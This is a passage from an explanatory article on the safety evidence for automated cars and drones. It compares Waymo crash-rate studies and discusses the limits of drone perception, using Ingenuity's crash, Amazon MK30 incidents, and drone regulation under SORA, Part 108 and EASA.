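The largest difference is probably what counts as a crash. Much of Cummings's data came from the federal reports, which included very minor contacts. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 18% of Waymo's reported crashes would have reached the police if a person had been driving an ordinary car. Applying that share to Cummings's figure reduces Waymo's rate from 10 to about 1.8 crashes per million miles.

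The human rate may also use a different unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed cars. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so Waymo argues that the human rate should be the number of crashed cars per mile. In police data, each crash involves about 1.8 cars on average. The size of Cummings's human figure suggests that it counts crashes. If so, multiplying it by 1.8 gives about 4.0 crashed cars per million miles, nearly the same as the IIHS rate. With both corrections, her data would put Waymo about 55% below human drivers.

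This reconciliation is rough, because the periods and places differ and her data include cars with a safety driver. But it suggests that the studies differ mainly in how they count crashes, and that the IIHS method is fairer for comparing automated cars with human drivers.

Cummings also compared the companies with drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft, who had nearly 1,400 crashes per 100 million miles. She told Land Line that Waymo was at best on par with them. In the podcast, she said these drivers crash so often largely because they have to watch their phones for new rides.

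The rate for such drivers depends even more on the definition of a crash. One study that Kusano and colleagues cite used sensors and video to find nearly every contact involving a group of cars in San Francisco, most of them used for ride-hailing. It found 64.9 contacts per million miles, about 11 times the rate of police-reported crashes for all drivers in the county, so people's record would look far worse if they had to report every scrape.

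The uncertainty in the rate comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the automated cars have had and how much the two rates differ. Once there are billions of human miles to compare with, more human miles add almost nothing. Land Line therefore gives the wrong reason when it says the comparison is not statistically significant because automated cars had driven only millions of miles and people drive trillions.

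By Cummings's count, only about 10% of the crashes happened because the car failed to detect an object, although a car may also make the opposite error and brake for an object that isn't there. Nearly a third followed unexpected behaviour by someone else that a careful driver might have anticipated, such as opening the door of a parked car.

### Do other drivers hit these cars from behind more often?

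In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay, Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seem to have roughly twice the rate of rear-end collisions that human-driven cars do, but she didn't give the data behind this claim. Fortune (2015) reported an early University of Michigan study that found other drivers ran into the back of self-driving cars 50% more often than into conventional ones.

The IIHS study found no such increase for Waymo's driverless cars. Other drivers hit them from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, or 0.26 per million miles, 40% below the rate of 0.43 for human-driven cars. The confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the reduction could be due to chance, but a doubling is very unlikely. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human-driven cars.

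Cummings's later analysis shows how both claims could arise. Land Line reports that nearly half of the crashes she studied were rear-end collisions, about twice the proportion among human drivers. A proportion can double while the rate per mile falls. In the IIHS data, cars hit from behind account for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, also nearly twice as many. The relationship is

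ratio of proportions = ratio of rates / ratio of overall crash rates = 0.60 / 0.32 ≈ 1.9.

Crashes in which Waymo's cars were hit from behind fell less than its other crashes, so they make up a larger share of those that remain. The company's newest figures show the same pattern. Front-to-rear collisions, whether the Waymo car was in front or behind, make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo still had 48% fewer of these collisions per mile than expected from human drivers.

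These figures don't rule out phantom braking by the automated cars. Teoh and colleagues judged an automated car to be the main or possible main contributor in 7 of 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies. The automated car was the rear car in only three of the 53, so in at least four of those seven it was hit from behind. The crash descriptions come from the companies, which have an interest in blaming the driver behind. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also acknowledge that its cars are hit from behind in notably different ways from human-driven cars.

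Automated cars could also have more minor bumps than ordinary drivers do. The IIHS researchers excluded 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes in the reports as too minor for a person to report. If automated cars often stop abruptly at low speed, most of the resulting bumps would be in that group. No comparable count exists for ordinary drivers, so we can't tell whether 209 is high.

### What the averages leave out

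A low average crash rate is good evidence about the usual mix of trips, but it can hide poor performance in rare conditions. In Waymo's newest figures, the rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the average human rate. Suppose 1% of those miles were in light fog, and the cars crashed there at twice the average human rate. The overall rate would still be 0.67 if the rate in all other conditions were 0.60.

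None of these studies calculates separate crash rates for different weather or light. The IIHS study comes closest, because it records the conditions in which crashes happened:

| | Waymo crashes | Human crashes |
|---|---|---|
| In the dark | 41% | 27% |
| On a wet road | 3% | 5% |

Teoh and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as relative risks, because they had no mileage by condition. If Waymo's cars and human drivers did the same share of their driving in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be about 52% lower than the human rate in the dark and 74% lower in the light. The two rates in the dark would be equal only if Waymo's share of driving in the dark were less than half the human share. That seems unlikely for a taxi service that runs all night, so Waymo's crash rate is probably lower than the human rate in the dark too.

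Rain is harder to judge because Waymo had only two crashes on wet roads and keeps its cars out of heavy rain. If wet roads made up half as large a share of Waymo's driving as of human driving, two crashes would be compatible with a wet-road crash rate anywhere from far below the human rate to about 40% above it. The tables have no category for fog.

NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require companies to disclose mileage. Teoh and colleagues want monthly figures by location, divided into supervised and driverless miles, but even those wouldn't separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in clear weather. A company could make that separation itself, because its cars record where they are and what their sensors detect. Equivalent figures for human drivers are harder to get. Waymo says its mileage data for human drivers come only as annual averages, so it can't adjust for time of day.

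Nobody can tell whether an automated car handles fog better than people do until someone measures how much people drive in fog. But a company could already compare its own crash rates in light fog and clear weather to see how much the fog raises the risk.

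## How do the problem and the safeguards differ for drones?

A car can usually stop when its vision system fails, but a drone has to stay in the air until it finds somewhere clear to land. Its camera also views people from above and far away, so each person may cover only a few pixels. But a drone can often avoid flying over people or near other aircraft, so aviation rules rely more on keeping drones away from people than on proving that their vision systems recognise everything. In the best-known recent drone accidents, investigators have not blamed a learned object detector.

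### How many pixels does a person cover?

The size of an object in an image is

pixels = focal length in pixels × object size / distance.

The focal length in pixels measures how much the lens and camera chip together magnify the scene. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 0.5 metres wide and 100 metres away spans 1,000 × 0.5 / 100 = 5 pixels. The table uses the same focal length for other objects.

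| Object | Width | Distance | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.5 m | 30 m | 17 |
| Person | 0.5 m | 100 m | 5 |
| Steel bar in a crane | 0.1 m | 100 m | 1 |
| Overhead cable | 0.01 m | 20 m | 0.5 |
| Wings of a light aircraft | 10 m | 2,000 m | 5 |

Detection depends on viewpoint as well as distance. From the side, a standing person 1.7 metres tall would fill an area of about 5 by 17 pixels at 100 metres. From straight above, only the head and shoulders are visible, and they might fill 5 by 3 pixels. A detector trained on street-level images has learned from legs, faces and upright outlines, none of which is visible from that angle.

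Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. If the software reduces a picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the person shrinks from 5 pixels to less than 2. The software could instead cut the picture into six tiles and process each at full resolution, but that takes about six times as much computing.

Flying at 50 metres instead of 100 doubles the person's width to 10 pixels. But it also halves the width of ground in the picture, from 192 metres to 96, so a search takes twice as many passes. A longer lens has the same drawback. A change in altitude can therefore cause distribution shift by itself. If a detector was trained on images taken from 50 metres, people seen from 100 metres will be half as wide as those in its training images.

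Fog adds to the difficulty. By the fog equation, when visibility is 300 metres, a pedestrian 25 metres ahead of a car keeps about 78% of their contrast, while a person directly below a drone at 100 metres keeps about 37%.

### Weight, power and vibration

A car can carry several lidars and a powerful computer, but on a small drone every extra gram shortens the flight. The power a drone needs to hover rises roughly with its weight to the power of 1.5. If a 1-kilogram drone can hover for 30 minutes, adding a 200-gram lidar raises that power by about 31% and cuts the flight to about 23 minutes. If that drone needs 150 watts to hover, a computer that draws 20 watts would by itself cut the flight to about 26 minutes.

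Engineers can save weight by leaving out a second sensor, and save power by running a smaller network on a shrunken image. Both choices make the drone more dependent on what one camera sees.

Propellers also shake the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tilt of a tenth of a degree during one exposure smears the image by about 1.7 pixels, a third of the width of the person in the example. The long exposures needed at night make the blur worse. A motorised mount can steady the camera, but it adds weight. Over months, vibration can also loosen the camera and change its direction, a fault that Shahbeigi and colleagues also list for cars.

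### Finding objects and military targets

Small objects are among the first that a detector loses in bad weather. The anti-drone detector described earlier already missed most of its targets in moderate fog. Its camera was not on a drone, but its targets, like small objects seen from a drone, covered few pixels and had little contrast.

Armed forces publish little about how well their systems recognise targets in unfamiliar conditions. In December 2021, Defense One reported an example from Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. An experimental system was trained to find a single missile viewed at a slant. When it was given images of several missiles from almost straight above, it was right only about 25% of the time, yet its confidence stayed high. Both the angle and the number of missiles had changed, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint.

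Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, was right about 60% of the time, and around 30% in snow. These figures and Simpson's are summaries for journalists, not published experiments. Without the images, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the snow itself and how much from a lack of snowy training pictures.

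Cummings doesn't think putting a person in charge solves the problem. In a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, she argued that people also make targeting errors, and that the debate should focus on certifying that a weapon works as intended. Her rule against using generative AI in safety-critical systems would also bar generative AI from controlling weapons.

Certifying a weapon would pose the same difficulty as certifying a car, because testers have to choose which conditions to test. Weapons may be harder to certify, since an enemy can deliberately create conditions that the testers left out, for example by covering a tank with branches.

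### Navigating by the ground below

A drone that loses its satellite signal can estimate its speed by watching the ground move past. The software picks out distinctive points, such as rocks, and measures how far they shift between frames. Over flat ground,

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × speed × time between frames / height.

When a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels moves sideways at 1 metre a second, 12 metres above the ground, points on the ground shift by about 1.4 pixels between frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart. The software uses this relationship to calculate the speed from the shift.

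NASA's Ingenuity helicopter used this method on Mars, tracking image features without a learned object detector. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after serious inflight anomaly* explains that the camera took 30 frames a second and that the method works well only if the software knows the exact time between frames. If two frames are a fifteenth of a second apart and the software assumes a thirtieth, it calculates twice the true speed. On an earlier flight, losing a single image disrupted the helicopter's navigation, but it still landed safely.

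Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024, ended in a crash. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes a short vertical hop over steep, smooth ripples of sand. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend 19 seconds after takeoff. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had lost contact.

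Photographs suggest that Ingenuity was moving sideways quickly when it landed. Of several explanations that fit the data, NASA considers it most likely that the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple hard and tilted, and the strain snapped all four rotor blades. In SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, names bland terrain as the root cause, possibly combined with steep slopes. Slopes can matter because the navigation method was designed for flat ground. On a slope, nearby points shift further in the camera image than distant ones, even at the same flight speed.

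Motion sensors can replace the camera for a few seconds, but their errors build up. If the measured acceleration is off by 0.1 metres per second squared, the estimated speed is off by 1.2 metres per second after 12 seconds, which is about the time between the loss of features and the landing.

The crash shows that vision software can be brittle even when it doesn't use neural networks. Ingenuity's engineers had designed its navigation for flat, pebbly ground and no more than five flights, but it flew 72 times and eventually reached ground that didn't fit the design. It had survived a flight over sand on 22 December 2023, its 70th, but that didn't mean it would survive another. NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the area it crossed that day as the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless terrain the helicopter had flown over.

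Engineers could state this limit in measurable terms, unlike a neural network's, because software can count the features it is tracking. But an alarm would have been little help 12 metres above the sand unless the helicopter had another good way to measure its sideways speed.

Drones on Earth can have the same problem over calm water, fresh snow or desert. Some drones also match the camera's view to a stored satellite picture, which corrects position errors that would otherwise grow. An uncorrected speed error of 0.1 metres a second puts a drone 60 metres off course after 10 minutes. But snow or a harvest can make the ground look different from the stored picture, and at night an ordinary camera may capture almost no detail.

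### Avoiding other aircraft

Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second towards a light aircraft that is coming the other way at 60. If the drone first detects the aircraft 2 kilometres away, they would collide 22 seconds later. At that distance, the wings span 5 pixels, but the body may be less than 1 pixel wide. An aircraft on a collision course also stays at nearly the same point in the image, so software that looks for movement can easily miss it.

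American rules require at least 3 miles (4.8 kilometres) of visibility for ordinary drone flights, according to Crassidis's *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule*. At that visibility, the fog equation predicts that a person 100 metres away would keep about 94% of their contrast, and an aircraft 2 kilometres away only about 29%. Weather that is clear enough for finding people can therefore be too hazy for finding aircraft.

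Radio can make up for this because many aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, and a drone can receive these signals in fog or darkness. If an aircraft lacks this equipment, the drone or somebody on the ground has to see it.

### Cranes, cables and a blocked landing

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically and then flies like a plane. In an emergency, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, it switches back to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear place to land. Amazon calls this a safe contingent landing, and it is the drone's equivalent of a minimal risk condition. A car can often reach that condition by braking in its lane, but the drone needs working perception to land safely.

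Amazon tested this function in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a drone hovering over a delivery area where staff had deliberately left a cart. Another employee then flew a second drone above the first. The NTSB classed the result as a collision with terrain or an object, with substantial damage. The test shows how obstacles above and below can leave a drone with few escape routes, but one deliberately difficult test can't give a failure rate.

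On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on a clear morning. The independent website that carries NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) reproduces the investigators' factual account, which gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
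| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits it |

*October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025) gives the time of the second collision. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 60 metres and that the drones struck it at 46 to 50 metres. The first drone's planned and last recorded heights were both about 61 metres. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the impact wrecked the drones and a battery caught fire.

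There is no published finding of a faulty sensor or a probable cause. Visibility was 10 miles and the wind was calm, so weather doesn't explain the crash. The published account doesn't establish whether the drones' perception systems detected the boom. An MK30 cruises at about 30 metres a second. With half a second to react and braking of 5 metres per second squared, it would need about 105 metres to stop, though it might swerve instead. At 105 metres, a thin steel bar would be about 1 pixel wide in the example camera, but the whole boom would be much wider.

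The clearest failure was in Amazon's routine for checking the route. It scanned the area about half an hour before the crane went up and would not have scanned again until around midday. The first collision also didn't prevent the second. The first drone took less than two minutes to reach the crane, so if the second was flying the same outbound route, it took off several minutes after the first crashed.

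Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's own review found no fault in its systems and that the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. The inspections address the gap in the scans, but Amazon's conclusion doesn't explain why the drones didn't avoid a large object in clear air. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told regulators that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

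Thin objects remain a hazard even at low speed. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then landed itself safely with some damage to its propellers. FLYING reports that the FAA (Federal Aviation Administration), the American aviation regulator, opened an inquiry, while the NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board) considered it too minor to investigate. In the example above, a cable 1 centimetre thick spans only half a pixel at 20 metres and one pixel at 10 metres.

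### The drones that thought they had landed

Two other MK30s crashed at the Pendleton range on 16 December 2024, within minutes of each other. The cause involved the lidar that measured height, not a camera. According to Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, carried in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty lidar readings made the software register the drones as being on the ground, so it switched off their propellers. One drone was 66 metres up and the other 56. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 km/h.

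The sources agree that a software update played a part in the crashes, but they disagree about the weather. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, a wrong altitude indication after a recent software update. It mentions neither rain nor lidar. According to Bloomberg, the drones were flying in light rain, and the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The update is therefore the better-supported cause, and the role of rain is uncertain.

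An earlier model, the MK27, also had two metal switches underneath that were pressed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a single false lidar reading would not have been enough. Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented an accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the switches and now used several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause a crash.

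Flying in a new place, the Arizona desert, exposed another weakness. Amazon found that dust could interfere with its drones' height readings in very rare cases. It voluntarily paused deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in April. According to an FAA spokesperson, the agency approved the company's changes, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March.

### Keeping drones away from people

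A drone can hurt people on the ground whichever part of it fails. Regulators can therefore limit the harm without listing every way its vision might go wrong. A simple estimate is

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per hour × people per square metre × area hit × chance that a person hit dies.

Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours and hits an area of 10 square metres, and half of the people it hits die. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, we would expect 2.5 deaths per million flight hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, the expected death rate is 500 times lower. If fog made the drone crash ten times as often, the rate over farmland would still be 50 times lower than over the city in clear air.

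European operators whose flights fall outside the basic rules generally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). They first work out a ground-risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A parachute or a similar measure can lower this class. They then assess the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two results determine how much evidence the operator must give the authority.

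A car can't reduce its risk in the same way, because pedestrians and other drivers share the road with it. The closest equivalent is an ODD limited to motorways or quiet streets. SORA's weakness is that it depends on good estimates of how many people are below and how often the drone will crash, and a new type of drone has little history from which to estimate its crash rate.

Limits on where a drone may fly can sometimes replace a perception system. Titan Protection and Consulting, a security company in Kansas, has US permission to fly drones within 50 feet of the ground or of the highest object on a property. Its president told Aerospace America that this let the company operate safely without a system to detect and avoid other aircraft, because other aircraft mostly fly much higher. The limit does not prevent collisions with obstacles on the property, such as cables.

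### The American rule on flying out of sight

Most American drone operators must keep the aircraft in view, so a person can notice an approaching plane even if the drone can't detect it. Companies such as Amazon need special permission to fly beyond visual line of sight. The FAA wants to replace these case-by-case permissions with a general rule called Part 108.

FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes performance-based rules, which mostly specify what a drone must achieve and leave the choice of equipment open. The rules would cover low-altitude flights and the traffic-management services that support them. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes limits that depend on the drone's weight, the fleet size and the number of people below. Drones still could not carry passengers under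 the proposal.

The Part 108 rule was not final on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline of 7 December. The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

The most disputed part concerns right of way. Today, aircraft with people on board have priority over drones. Under the proposal, a pilot whose aircraft doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone. Exceptions include aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

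This would reduce the drone's need to recognise a distant aircraft, but the pilot would have to spot something much harder to see. A drone 2 metres wide looks as small at 400 metres as a 10-metre aircraft does at 2 kilometres. If the drone and the pilot's aircraft were 400 metres apart and approaching each other at 90 metres a second, the pilot would have between four and five seconds to react. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft.

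### What aviation asks of a neural network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed advice about machine learning than most road rules do. Its March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet the most advanced automation, which would act without human oversight.

EASA asks developers to define an ODD for the learned component as well as for the aircraft. They then have to show that the training and test data cover it, that the network's outputs remain stable when its inputs change slightly, and that the system can detect when inputs leave the ODD. For a camera that looks for landing sites, an ODD could include height, viewing angle, light and type of ground. If the developers included "textured ground" and measured texture in each image, the software could detect ground with too little of it, like the sand beneath Ingenuity.

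In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Neither the concept paper nor the consultation document is binding by itself. Both depend on coverage, which the National Academies consider hard to define.

The UN rules for automated cars are less specific about how to check a network's training data. In the United States, the difference is more about who approves changes. Carmakers can usually release new software without federal approval, whereas Amazon had its altitude changes approved before it resumed deliveries. The approval process gives an aviation regulator a chance to ask how an update behaves in rain or dust, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask.
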